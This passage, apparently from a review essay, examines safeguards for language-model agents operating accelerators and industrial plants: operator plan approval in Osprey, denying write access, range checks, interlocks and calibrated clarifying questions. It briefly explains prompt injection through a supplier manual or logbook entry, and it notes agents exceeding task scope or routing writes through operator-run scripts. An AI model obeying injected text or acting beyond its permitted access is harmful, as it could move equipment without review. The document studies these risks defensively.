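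Restricted English also doesn't supply requirements that nobody wrote. An engineer who enters only the rule about the low tank will get a proof for the pump that never starts. The same goes for facts about the plant. To catch the program that waits for flowing water, an engineer could add the assumption that if the pump is off in one scan, no water flows in the next:

G (¬pump → X ¬flow)

If the system starts at rest, the model checker can show that the pump never runs. But someone has to realise that this matters, and running the program against even a crude simulation of the pump might reveal the problem sooner.

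## Fourth view: show the operator the plan and wait for approval

Under the fourth view, the agent shows the operator what it is about to do, and nothing moves until the operator agrees. A model checker can compare a program with a specification, but no software can tell whether the specification matches what the operator had in mind, so supporters of this view conclude that the operator has to check.

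Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, set out the argument using programs written in Ansible, a language for configuring remote computers from one control computer. A generated program is correct if it does what the user wants, and usually many different programs would. But only the user knows what they want, and a user who can't read Ansible can't tell whether a program does it. The only other evidence is the request, which leaves things out. So somebody still has to ask the user, however much the software checks. Councilman and colleagues regard this as a property of the problem rather than a design choice.

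One of their examples is a request to copy a file from one path to another. This could mean copying within the remote computer, from the control computer to the remote one, or the reverse. They intended the first meaning, but all six language models they tried copied the file from the control computer, so taking the majority answer would not have helped.

The argument is hard to dispute, but it shows only that the user's confirmation is necessary, not that the user will notice a mistake. It also applies only to the person who gave the instruction. If a physicist makes a request and the operator on shift approves it, the operator may know the state of the machine better but still not know what the physicist meant.

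### A query that the user can read

Approving a program means little if the user can't read it. Councilman and colleagues therefore put a formal query between the request and the program. The query reads almost like English, but it has a fixed, precise meaning:

```
move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"
```

Each instruction starts with a verb, such as "move" or "install", followed by a description of the object and arguments introduced by words such as "from" and "to". Longer queries can contain several instructions and conditions. Here the word "remote" appears twice, so it is clear which computer holds the file.

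Like NASA's restricted English, the formal query language has fixed meanings, but it hides technical names more thoroughly. The query contains "install numpy", and a hand-compiled knowledge base supplies the package name, which is python3-numpy on Debian. If the query contained package names, a user who didn't know them could easily approve the wrong one.

A control-room version might read "set return temperature of loop 1 to 18 °C". An operator who meant the supply water would have a fair chance of noticing the word "return", probably a better chance than if they saw only a channel name. But the operator would no longer see the channel, so the facility's knowledge base would have to connect the phrase to the right one.

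After the user approves the query, software compares the generated program with it and can list anything else the program does or assumes. For the cooling water, the list might include "closes the valve to the laser". This is the most attractive part of the design, because operators would probably find it easier to object to an unwanted action on a list than to think of every one in advance. However, the software needs a description of what each command affects, and Councilman and colleagues had to write these by hand. The list could also become too long to read in a cooling circuit, where moving one valve changes the flow in every branch.

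The checking software was tested on 1,260 programs for 21 tasks, written by six language models that were mostly small and are now old. Only 334 of the programs were correct. The software accepted 277 of these, along with 70 of the 926 incorrect ones, so about one accepted program in five was wrong. Sixty-one of those 70 would have worked under assumptions that did not hold in the test. For one file-copying task, the software accepted 49 of the 60 programs even though they wrongly took the file from the control computer. They would have worked if that computer had held an identical file.

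The software can report such assumptions, but in this test it accepted the programs without showing the assumptions to anyone. In the best case for human review, a user would have read them and rejected all 61 programs, leaving 286 accepted programs, of which 9 (about 3%) were wrong. Councilman and colleagues wrote the formal queries themselves and did not test whether users could understand the queries or would read the lists of assumptions.

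### From a conversation to a plan

Osprey, a software framework from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, brings this kind of review to control rooms. The Accelerator Assistant, the agent that ran the insertion-device experiment at the Advanced Light Source (ALS), is built on Osprey. Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc (2025) describe the original design in *Osprey*.

A language model first reduces the conversation to a short description of the task, using the facility's databases and the user's saved notes to interpret unfamiliar terms. This keeps later prompts short, but a mistake here affects everything that follows. If the operator said an hour ago that the laser group was working tonight and the description omits it, the planner may never receive that information.

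The model then decides separately whether each available tool is relevant, using examples written for that tool. Only the relevant tools go to the planner, so a facility can add many tools without making every planning prompt longer.

The planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and each step specifies which earlier results it needs. In a tutorial that uses simulated data, a user asks which turbines on a wind farm have performed badly over the past two weeks and need maintenance. The plan has six steps:

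1. Work out the dates.
2. Fetch the turbine readings.
3. Fetch the wind speeds.
4. Look up the performance standards.
5. Calculate and rank the turbines' efficiency.
6. Write the report.

The planner added wind speeds, which the user never mentioned, and anyone who reads the plan can see the addition. When planning mode is on, the software pauses at this point so the user can approve, edit or reject individual steps.

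Some steps require new code. In the Accelerator Assistant, the model outlines what the code should achieve, defines the format of the results, and then writes a short Python program. Software scans the program for risky patterns, and the operator can read it before it runs. The program runs in a container, an environment with restricted access to the rest of the system. The program can fetch and analyse data in read-only mode, and can also change settings on the machine in write-enabled mode.

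### Why a whole plan is easier to review

Many agents choose one action, look at the result and then choose the next. Hellert and colleagues argue that such agents can lose track of the goal or miss dependencies between steps, and that they give people few natural opportunities to intervene before an irreversible action.

Suppose an operator asks an agent to switch the cooling from chiller A to chiller B. An agent that seeks approval one step at a time first asks to stop chiller A. The operator agrees because the switch requires it. The agent then asks to start chiller B, but by then the equipment has no cooling. If the agent had shown the complete plan first, the operator could have seen that the steps were in the wrong order and swapped them before either happened.

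However, a plan written before any tool runs cannot contain values the tools have yet to find. In the wind-farm example, the system looks up the standard only at the fourth step, and finds that a turbine needs maintenance if its efficiency is below 75%. A user who approved the plan agreed to the lookup without seeing that number. A second approval, after the lookup and before anyone acts on the result, would give the user a chance to object.

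### The insertion-device experiment

The best-documented use of Osprey is the ALS experiment. The user wanted to know whether the beam's vertical size showed hysteresis, meaning that it depended on whether an insertion device had opened or closed to reach a given gap.

A small language model turned the request's "last three days" into exact dates, and the agent produced three scripts:

| Script | Task | Access to the machine |
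|---|---|---|
| Range | Calculate the minimum and maximum gap from the archived data | Read-only |
| Scan | Sweep the gaps in both directions, with 30 points and five beam-size measurements at each | Write-enabled |
| Plot | Draw the beam size against the gap | Read-only |

The ALS configured the system to require operator approval for all write access. The scan script contained the limits that the range script had calculated, so an operator who read it could check the actual numbers before any device moved. This partly solves the problem of values missing from the plan.

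Waiting and measuring took about 6 seconds at each point. Assuming 30 points in each direction, a full sweep takes about 6 minutes per device, plus the time to move it. The whole measurement took about an hour, so a single approval could have authorised an hour of movement.

The plots showed no significant hysteresis, as the physicists had expected, and the beam size stayed stable across the full range of gaps. This is a weak test of the translation, because the plots would also have been flat if the agent had recorded some other steady signal instead of the beam size. The physicists may well have checked the channel, but Hellert and colleagues do not mention such a check in their account of the experiment.

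The user asked for a sweep from the maximum gap to the minimum and back, which leaves each device at its maximum gap. The device may not have started there. If the user expected the devices to return to their earlier settings, the script needed extra lines, and a reviewer would have had to notice if they were missing. The published account does not say whether the script included them.

The claimed hundredfold cut in preparation time is a rough estimate. It would be correct if the agent reduced five hours of work to three minutes. But the paper on Osprey's design gives "a couple of hours" to find the channels, retrieve the data and write the scripts by hand, which would make the reduction about fortyfold. Neither paper reports a timed comparison with an expert or states whether the few minutes include the operator's review. The measurement still takes an hour, so even using the five-hour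 estimate, the total time fell from about six hours to one, which is still a large saving for a physicist.

The experiment is one demonstration, and Hellert and colleagues do not report how often the agent mistranslated requests or how many plans and scripts operators corrected or rejected. Without those figures, we can't tell how many mistakes the agent made or whether the approval step caught them.

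### Operating experience in 2026

*Status of Osprey*, by Hellert, Martino and colleagues, reports that seven US Department of Energy accelerator facilities had deployed Osprey by May 2026. Berkeley Lab says fusion facilities and astronomical observatories are adopting it too.

Osprey's developers have since replaced their own planner with a general-purpose coding agent, currently Claude Code. Such agents change within weeks, and a small team cannot keep up by maintaining its own. The planner that ran the ALS experiment is no longer part of Osprey, so the results may not fully apply to the new version.

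Software first blocks obviously unsafe code, but the operator still approves, changes or rejects the proposed action. After approval, software checks the action against a list of permitted channels and the limits for each one. *Safety Architectures for Agentic AI in High-Stakes Accelerator Control* (Hellert, 2026) describes separate confirmations for plans, code and writes, as well as limits on the rate of commands. The automatic checks can stop an out-of-range value that a tired operator approved, but not a wrong value within the limits.

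At LCLS, the X-ray laser at SLAC, Osprey responded to a request for a tune-up by setting up an optimiser, choosing the algorithm, variables, ranges and objectives from the records of earlier runs. Setting up such a run by hand takes up to 15 minutes. Hellert and colleagues write that the optimisation substantially improved pulse intensity, but they give no figure. This use combines the second and fourth views, because an operator can review the objective and the ranges but cannot realistically approve every move the optimiser makes.

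The Advanced Photon Source (APS), a light source near Chicago, uses Osprey more cautiously. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the deployment there is read-only, and that the agent can write only as part of well-defined measurement procedures. One procedure measures the beam's emittance, which describes how widely the particles spread in position and direction. The agent chooses the configuration and starts an existing routine, but does not write the scan itself. Osprey would allow it to write its own control logic, but Du and colleagues consider a validated routine more robust. A familiar routine with a few parameters is also much easier for an operator to approve than a new program.

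They likewise recommend giving the agent at the facility's beamlines a single function for acquiring an image, instead of separate commands for the motors, shutter and detector. In one session, a user asked for a fine scan around the centre of an interface visible in an overview image. The agent fitted a line to the interface, calculated its centre and called one scan function with the coordinates (1000, −2624). One call is quick to approve, but a user may not be able to tell from two numbers whether the scan is in the right place. A mark on the overview image would be easier to check.

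The approval step also depends on how engineers connect the software. Du and colleagues describe BAIT MCP, a tool server that moves equipment as soon as it receives a command. Its designers leave approval to the program the operator is using, which avoids confusing duplicate requests. But if someone connects an agent program that doesn't ask for approval, the equipment will move without review.

### When there is little time to ask

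How long approval takes depends on what the operator has to approve. The ALS sweep, with 30 points in each direction, involves 60 moves per device. If the operator approved each move, ten devices would require 600 approvals, adding 50 minutes to the experiment at five seconds each. Approving the scan script once avoids this, but the operator then has to understand the script.

Reviewing a plan is harder during a fault. If pressure is rising in the beam pipe, a careful review could take so long that the operator loses the beam, and a hurried one may not catch much. Supporters can reply that a language model shouldn't be responsible for actions that must happen within seconds, which interlocks and conventional controllers already handle. But that doesn't address faults that develop over several minutes, when an operator badly needs help but has little time to read a plan.

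The developers' main answer is to require approval only for sensitive steps. Osprey lets facilities require approval for every step or only for sensitive ones, and operators can change the setting during a session. If "sensitive" means anything that writes to the machine, the agent can search archives and draw plots without interrupting anyone. At a facility where most uses are read-only, this removes most of the delay.

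But mistakes in a command can begin in a read-only step. If the range script at the ALS had used the wrong channel, the scan script would have contained the wrong limits. The operator would have seen two plausible numbers in a script that otherwise looked correct. A request to approve a write should therefore show where its numbers came from, including the channel and the dates.

Exempting some writes from approval is riskier, because their effects depend on the state of the machine. Closing the laser's cooling valve may be harmless during a shutdown but damaging during an experiment. A fixed list of sensitive commands would therefore also have to specify the conditions under which each one needs approval. The ALS avoids this problem by requiring approval for all writes, which interrupts operators more often.

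Operators could save time in an emergency by approving some procedures in advance, but the machine may have changed by the time a procedure is needed. Ordinary approvals can also go out of date, since Osprey can save a paused session and resume it later. An operator who approves a lower water temperature at two o'clock may not want it at three, after the laser group has started work. Du and colleagues recommend tying each approval to a specific device, change and set of conditions, and having software recheck the approval just before execution. They add that an agent's memory of a past approval must not authorise a later action.

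Another agent could also change the machine between approval and execution. At the APS, Osprey does not yet arbitrate between agents trying to control the same accelerator subsystem. Du and colleagues have not found this a practical problem while write access is so restricted, but they expect to need explicit arbitration as agents become more autonomous and more sessions run at once.

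## Fifth view: give language models no write access

Approval protects the machine only if the operator reads the plan carefully and the machine has not changed by the time the plan runs. Supporters of the fifth view would rather not depend on either condition. They would let a language model read channels, search documents and suggest actions, but only people and conventional software could change a value. If the model misread a request, the operator would see a wrong answer on a screen, but no equipment would move.

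The strongest argument for this view is that ordinary language is too imprecise to command dangerous equipment. Supporters say that formal notation exists to remove this imprecision, and that an agent that takes orders in plain English and writes to the machine brings it back. The argument applies regardless of how good today's models are.

### Dijkstra on natural-language programming

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made this case long before language models existed. His *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979) begins with people who blamed computers for obeying instructions that contained an obvious mistake. Programming languages had helped, because many silly mistakes now produced an error message instead of a wrong answer. But the computer still carried out any nonsense that followed the rules of the language.

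Some people proposed instructing computers in English or Dutch so that the machine would do more of the work and the person less. Dijkstra replies that changing the interface can leave both sides with more work, because communicating across it is work too. He writes that designers had come to prefer narrow interfaces for this reason.

His evidence is the history of mathematics. He argues that Greek mathematics got stuck because it remained verbal and pictorial, that Islamic algebra died when it returned to prose, and that Europe made progress thanks to the symbols of Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and later Boole. This history is very compressed, and the Greeks proved a great deal in words, but his main point doesn't depend on all of it. Anyone working with a formal text has to follow only a few simple rules, and those rules exclude many kinds of nonsense that are almost impossible to avoid in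 ordinary language. He writes that the "naturalness" of people's own language comes down to the ease of making statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

"Bring the cooling water down to 18 degrees" sounds complete, but it doesn't specify whether it means the supply or the return. A person who has to enter a channel name must choose one of them. Supporters of the fifth view want a person to keep making that choice.

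Dijkstra also had a "gut feeling" that machines programmed in ordinary language would be as difficult to make as to use. They took decades to make, but they now exist. The insertion-device experiment at the Advanced Light Source (ALS) doesn't refute his argument that they would be difficult to use, because the request already contained nearly all the detail that a formal language would have required.

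A more serious gap in the argument is that formal rules exclude nonsense but not a sensible command that is the wrong one. A command that writes 18 to the return setpoint is as well formed as one that writes it to the supply setpoint, and the "-33" that sent Air Inter 148 into a mountain was a valid entry. People make such mistakes too, so removing a language model's write access removes only one source of them.

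An AI operator also produces formal text, such as a channel name or a script, that other people and programs can inspect. The first view partly follows Dijkstra's advice, since a closed list of functions is a narrow interface between the model and the machine. The interface between the human operator and the model remains wide, and someone still has to decide there which water the operator meant.

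### Freestone on giving orders

*AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command* (Freestone, 2026) updates the argument to cover agents. The Australian Army Research Centre published the paper, but Freestone's views are not necessarily the army's.

He defines communication as an attempt to command a receiver, that is, to control its behaviour without direct force. Human language evolved among people who partly cooperated and partly competed, so it leaves room for vagueness and deception, and listeners have to supply what speakers leave out. Engineers designed programming languages for complete cooperation. Each symbol has one meaning, and the programmer has to make everything explicit.

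Military orders fall between the two. Vague orders have led to disasters such as the charge of the Light Brigade, so armies use standard formats and phonetic alphabets, and require listeners to read messages back. Commanders still leave a lot unsaid. They don't usually tell a unit to avoid casualties, just as the operator in the cooling-water example doesn't mention the laser. Soldiers fill in the rest from their shared training.

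Freestone argues that the intent may be lost when an agent turns such an order into program code or a structured request to other software. He gives the example of a request for a flight "next Wednesday", at "around 7". The booking form needs one date and one time, so the agent has to decide which Wednesday the traveller meant and how far from seven o'clock is acceptable. He concludes that models will improve but the language people use to command them will not. If so, agents that take orders in ordinary language can never be reliable enough for high-stakes work. He acknowledges that this is "a big claim".

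Freestone's premise that English is imprecise is more convincing than his conclusion that language models should have no write access. English will not become more precise, but how much of an instruction's meaning is lost also depends on what the listener knows and whether it asks questions. Physicists and shift leaders already give operators spoken instructions, and control rooms still function. An agent that can read the logbook and the shift schedule could work out some of what an instruction leaves out, as operators do. Freestone would answer that people can be trusted partly because they face punishment and feel guilt or embarrassment, while an agent does neither. This may explain why organisations give people responsibility, but it doesn't show how often an agent gets an order wrong, and Freestone gives no error rates for people or agents.

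He has another argument that doesn't depend on ambiguity. A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text, so someone can hide an instruction in a document the model is likely to read, and the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In a control room, the hidden instruction might be in a supplier's manual or a copied logbook entry. An operator who phrased the request perfectly would still be exposed. Without write access, the model could give the operator bad advice but could not open a valve. For an industrial facility, this seems a better reason to withhold write access than the imprecision of English.

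Freestone's recommendations are less strict than the fifth view. He would use language models for low-stakes tasks such as summarising, translating and searching databases, and would not let agents issue orders or interact directly with command systems. But he would allow agents to control other systems if they have strict permissions and a person approves their actions, which is close to the fourth view. He also wants an agent to paraphrase its instructions before acting, and accepts that this takes extra time.

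### Which industries grant write access

Accelerators have gone furthest in giving language models write access. At the ALS, an agent can write to the machine once an operator approves, and at the Advanced Photon Source, it can write within a few fixed measurement procedures. A mistake at either facility usually results in lost beam time.

US nuclear plants use language models mainly to work with documents. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* traces this to November 2024, when the Californian company Atomic Canyon announced that its software was in use at the Diablo Canyon plant. The software can search a plant's procedures, maintenance history and engineering records. In August 2026, after a six-month pilot, Atomic Canyon and three industry organisations offered the whole US fleet an assistant called NIVA. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a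 new AI tool* (2026) says it is meant to help staff find their way through massive numbers of documents.

Adoption has been quick for such a cautious industry. According to an October 2026 IEEE Spectrum report, summarised in IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI* ("US nuclear reactors begin to adopt AI"), nearly all of the 94 US reactors had a chance to bring AI into their operations that year, and most accepted. To prepare NIVA, Atomic Canyon first downloaded 53 million pages of public records from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Yet its chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, expects people to keep making the operating decisions for a very long time. The nuclear engineer Xingang Zhao similarly cautioned in January 2025 that AI cannot replace the work of people in nuclear plants, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations*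 (2025).

Limiting language models to writing documents still leaves some risk. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) criticises proposals to have them write licensing documents, which regulators use to decide whether a nuclear plant is safe. A mistake in one of these documents could affect how people build or run a plant for years, even if the model has no access to the controls.

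Control rooms in other parts of the power industry are starting to use agents that watch the plant itself. In July, the automation company Emerson (2026) announced five agents for its Ovation control system, which serves power and water plants. It plans to launch them this autumn. One helps operators with sequences such as starting up a steam turbine. If the sequence stalls, the agent looks for the unmet condition and recommends a remedy. Another ranks alarms when hundreds arrive at once. Emerson promises that operators "always retain command" and that every recommendation goes through them.

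The announcement also describes the agents as "taking action with human approval". An agent needs no write access if an operator reads its recommendation and then enters the command. If the operator clicks "approve" and the software enters the command, the software needs write access, and the plant has adopted the fourth view. Emerson plans another 28 agents and a tool that lets customers build their own, so a plant that wants its agents only to advise will have to check whether each one needs write access.

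Some US government projects aim for much more automation. *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, July 2026) describes a partnership between Microsoft and the Department of Energy that aims in part to use AI to automate reactor control at national laboratories. POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines* describes a related project at Idaho National Laboratory, which plans to demonstrate an autonomous reactor driven by AI. The department hopes that AI can cut operating costs by more than half, although its plans also refer to keeping a "human in the loop". According to 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*, the department's Rian Bahran and other speakers went further at a symposium in Vienna in December 2025, describing a future in which AI designs, builds and even runs nuclear plants.

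These projects conflict with Lauderdale's forecast more clearly than with the fifth view. A reactor can run automatically without a language model controlling it. The fifth view allows a controller that uses MPC, or reinforcement learning like the agents at the Fadhili gas plant, with an objective that engineers fixed and tested in advance. The projects would conflict with the fifth view if operators could change the controller's objective by typing a sentence.

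### Official guidance

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and software that control physical equipment. The agencies accept that AI can be useful there, but they hold people responsible for safety and advise against letting language models make safety decisions. They also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system, which then needs no permanent connection into the control network. Such designs suit an AI system that gives advice much better than one that issues commands.

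Nuclear regulators have concentrated on how much autonomy a system has. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023–2027 distinguishes four levels. At the first, people make decisions using information from the machine. At the second, the machine plays a larger part in those decisions. At the third, it decides under human supervision, and at the fourth it decides without human intervention. A document assistant like NIVA would belong at or near the bottom, and an autonomous reactor at the third or fourth level. In a 2024 joint paper, the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators considered the consequences of a failure as well as the degree of autonomy.

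This guidance supports the fifth view for safety functions and for nuclear plants as they operate now, but it doesn't ban write access in general. An accelerator laboratory can still decide that a misplaced magnet setting is an acceptable risk.

### What limits and interlocks can stop

Opponents of the fifth view consider a ban unnecessary because other protections limit the harm. Engineers can list the channels an agent may write to, set a permitted range for each, and test commands in a simulator. Interlocks remain as a backstop. None of these protections depends on the agent understanding the request, and several also catch people's typing errors.

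Range checks are good at stopping dangerous values, but a wrong value inside the permitted range can pass. Suppose a pump feeds a tank at 80 litres per minute, and the software accepts any setting from 40 to 100. The operator says "drop the feed by 20", meaning 20 litres per minute, so the correct setting is 60. If the agent sets the feed to 20, the software rejects the command. If the agent takes "20" to mean 20%, it sets the feed to 64, and the software accepts it. Over an eight-hour night, the extra 4 litres per minute add 1,920 litres to the tank that the operator didn't want.

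A tighter limit wouldn't help much. A range that allowed 60 but not 64 would also block many ordinary requests. A cap on the size of each change that blocked the mistaken change from 80 to 64 would also block the intended one from 80 to 60, which is larger.

Testing the command in simulation probably wouldn't reveal the mistake either. At 64 litres per minute the simulated flow is steady and no alarm sounds, because 64 would be an acceptable setting if the operator had wanted it. Simulators are more useful for finding unexpected physical effects. Nuclearn (2026), which sells AI software to nuclear plants, announced in August that it would build a "sandbox" for assessing proposed plant changes. It will use GSE Solutions' plant simulators, which operators already train on. The sandbox could show that a change would overheat a pump, but an engineer would still have to decide whether it was the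 change they wanted.

Two permitted values can also be dangerous together. Suppose the agent sets the feed to 90 litres per minute while the pump that empties the tank runs at 50. Both values are within their ranges, but the tank gains 40 litres every minute. If it has room for another 2,000 litres, it overflows in 50 minutes. Limits on individual channels wouldn't prevent the overflow, but an interlock that closes the feed valve when the tank is nearly full would. The interlock responds to the level in the tank, so the engineers who installed it didn't have to predict the mistake.

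However, interlocks act late and often bluntly. The one in this example does nothing about the extra feed until the tank is nearly full, and then it may stop production. They also protect only what engineers chose to protect, which is more often equipment than product quality or experimental data. And they work only if the agent cannot change their thresholds.

Opponents are therefore right that these protections can limit the harm, but the remaining harm may still be substantial. The worst case is the most damage that any combination of permitted values can cause before an interlock acts. That may be an hour of bad data for an accelerator's users, or a ruined batch at a drug factory, where a temperature a few degrees off can spoil the product without endangering the equipment. Engineers can estimate this loss for their own facility, and the fifth view is most persuasive where the loss is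 large or irreversible.

A model may also understand the scope of its task and still exceed it. Clearer instructions may not prevent this, so the control system has to reject the model's commands.

### Advice without write access

Removing write access does not stop a mistranslation from reaching the machine, because an operator may act on a mistaken recommendation. If an agent misidentifies the condition that stalled a turbine start, the operator may spend an hour checking a healthy valve or override a necessary condition. The electrical engineer Simay Akar, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*, lists overreliance on poorly understood models among the risks for nuclear power. She also mentions bad data and unexpected behaviour in extraordinary situations, which is when operators would most want advice.

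Advice can be less safe than a direct command in one respect. An agent with write access can change only the channels on its list, whereas an operator can usually change many more. If the agent recommends a setting on a channel that engineers kept off its list, the operator may be able to enter it. The interlocks still apply to that change, but the protections built around the agent don't.

On the other hand, an operator who enters a command personally has to find the right control and look at it, which gives them another chance to notice a mistake. How often operators notice mistakes this way and how often a convincing diagnosis is wrong are both empirical questions.

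Engineers can also limit the language model's role in producing the advice. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory combined a language model with PRO-AID, an existing diagnostic tool. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* explains that PRO-AID identifies the fault using plant data and physics-based models, and that the aim is to present its findings clearly to operators. The language model would not have to find the fault itself, though it could still explain a correct diagnosis badly.

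Under the fifth view, operators also lose much of the saving in labour. The ALS experiment required dozens of moves for each insertion device, which would be tedious to enter by hand and would probably lead to mistakes. The obvious shortcut is to have the agent write a script that the operator runs from their own account. The language model then formally has no write access, but it has chosen every value that reaches the machine. To prevent this, a facility would have to control who writes its scripts as well as who runs them. Otherwise its safety depends, as in the fourth view, on whether the operator reads the script.

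## Can ambiguity be noticed before the machine acts?

People who trust AI operators to translate requests into commands expect them to notice when a request is unclear and ask about it before acting. Sceptics expect them to choose the most likely interpretation and carry it out without signalling any doubt. If AI operators do ask, a few seconds of conversation can resolve most of the errors described so far. Otherwise, the errors reach the equipment, and other safeguards have to stop them.

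### Three kinds of unclear request

Some requests contain words with several meanings. For example, "cooling water" can mean the supply or the return. An AI that knows the loop can list both readings and ask the operator which one they mean.

Other requests leave out a detail, such as the number that counts as "high" in the vacuum request. That limit could be almost any number, so the AI operator can't choose from a short list of interpretations. It has to notice the gap, then either ask an open question or look for the number in the alarm limits or the logbook.

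A request can also be clear but rest on a false belief about the plant. Suppose an operator says "drop the feed to 60 litres per minute" when the feed is already at 50. Writing 60 would raise the feed. The operator may have misread a screen or be thinking of another pump. The wording alone doesn't reveal the mistake, so the AI operator has to compare the request with the readback.

Researchers have mostly studied the first two kinds. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a paper on whether agents know when not to act, reviews earlier tests of clarification. One of them, Noisy-ToolBench, includes requests with factual errors as well as ambiguous and incomplete ones. Agents tested on it tended to make up missing values instead of asking for them. In the vacuum example, such an agent would choose its own limit for "high".

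### Conformal prediction

The main technique for deciding when to ask is conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's confidence into a list of candidates. Engineers start with past requests whose correct interpretations they know. For each one, the language model assigns a confidence between 0 and 1 to every candidate interpretation, and the engineers record

score = 1 − confidence in the correct interpretation.

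A high score means that the model gave the right answer little weight. With n past requests and an error allowance of ε, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

For 19 past requests and an allowance of 10%, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. If the three largest scores are 0.62, 0.70 and 0.91, the threshold is 0.70. For each new request, the system keeps every candidate with a score of at most 0.70, which means a confidence of at least 0.30.

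If the model gives the supply setpoint a confidence of 0.55, the return setpoint 0.38 and the neighboring loop 0.07, the first two pass and the system asks the operator to choose. If the operator had said "supply water" and the model had given that setpoint 0.94, only one candidate would pass and the system would act without asking.

If the new request comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, the score of its correct interpretation is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It falls in one of the lowest 18 places at least 90% of the time, so the correct interpretation passes at least that often. This holds even if the model's confidences are inaccurate, but a poor model produces a looser threshold and longer lists, so it asks more questions.

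The guarantee holds on average over requests like the old ones, not for each request, so it can hide poor performance on a less common kind. If nine requests in ten are routine and the rest are made during faults, the system can meet its 90% target when the correct interpretation passes for 95% of routine requests but only 45% of those made during faults. The ranking argument also no longer applies if operators start making a new kind of request.

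The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of past requests, so a threshold from one small set can cover fewer new requests than the target. With 19 past requests, about one set in ten gives a threshold that covers 81% of new requests or fewer. Stricter targets need more data. For an allowance of 1%, the formula gives no usable threshold with fewer than 99 past requests.

### Robots that ask for help

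*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced this technique to robots that plan with language models. In its system, KnowNo, the model reads an instruction and a description of the scene, then writes four possible next steps. Software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and labels each option with a letter. The model's probability for each letter serves as its confidence in that option. If someone asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one, both options may pass the confidence threshold, and the robot asks which bowl to use.

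KnowNo's calibration used 400 examples, with a slightly stricter threshold so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of calibration sets of that size. Labelling took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks. For multi-step tasks, each example's score comes from the step where the model was least confident in the right answer, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

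*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to translating robot instructions into temporal logic. The system builds each formula one piece at a time. It prompts GPT-4o ten times for the next piece and uses the frequency of each answer as the confidence in that answer. If more than one answer passes the threshold, the system repeats the process with a second model, DeepSeek V3, and keeps only the answers that pass for both models. It asks the user only if several answers remain.

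| System and test | Target | Correct | Tasks with a question to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, robot in a kitchen | 85% | 87% | 67% |
| KnowNo, sorting food in several steps | 75% | 76% | 92% |
| ConformalNL2LTL, GPT-4o alone | 99% | 98.2% | 36.5% |
| ConformalNL2LTL, both models | 99% | 99.2% | 4% |
| ConformalNL2LTL, both models, new kinds of task | 99% | 84.5% | 6% |

Both systems came close to their targets on familiar tasks. Without help, KnowNo's language model chose the right plan in only 62% of the kitchen tasks, so the questions were worth asking. But KnowNo asked for help on about two requests in three, which a control-room operator would not put up with. The rate was high partly because Ren and colleagues deliberately included ambiguous instructions and used an early language model. When they replaced it with the weaker GPT-3.5, the success rate stayed at 87% and the share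 of tasks with a question rose to 86%.

The second model in ConformalNL2LTL removed most of the questions with no loss of accuracy, but the last row of the table is much less encouraging. Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated the system on delivery tasks, then tested it on others, such as relaying messages and greeting people. The failure rate rose from about 1% to 15.5%, while the share of tasks with a question rose only from 4% to 6%. Some of the failures may have been harmless, because the system stops when the two models have no answer in common, and the published figures don't separate these stops from wrong formulas. Still, the system asked few extra questions on unfamiliar tasks, and in a control room, unfamiliar requests are likely to come during faults and commissioning, when the operator most needs it to ask.

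The method also relies on whoever labels the examples to resolve any ambiguity. One test instruction told the robot to stay out of a certain region until it reached a certain street, "while delivering" a pass from a house to an office. This could mean that the robot may start the delivery at any time, or only after it reaches the street. Sundarsingh and colleagues chose the first reading and counted the other as wrong. They point out that the guarantee may fail if the user reads such sentences differently from the person who labelled the examples. At the Korean beamline, two experts disagreed on a third of the system's responses, so a threshold calibrated by one might not suit the other.

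### Whether agents ask without being made to

Most agents have no calibrated threshold and leave the model to decide whether to ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) ran 100 sessions with each of three models, giving them incomplete office tasks and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Newer models have since replaced all three, but a spread this wide suggests that capable models don't automatically ask when a task is incomplete.

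The models also asked late, which is as worrying as the rates. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through its actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through. In a 20-action task, that is after about nine or ten actions. An office worker can usually undo a change to a document, but if an agent stops a chiller before asking which one the operator meant, the question comes too late. Engineers can fix much of this outside the model by having the control software reject every write until the agent has finished asking questions. This fits naturally into agents that plan before acting, as the original Osprey did.

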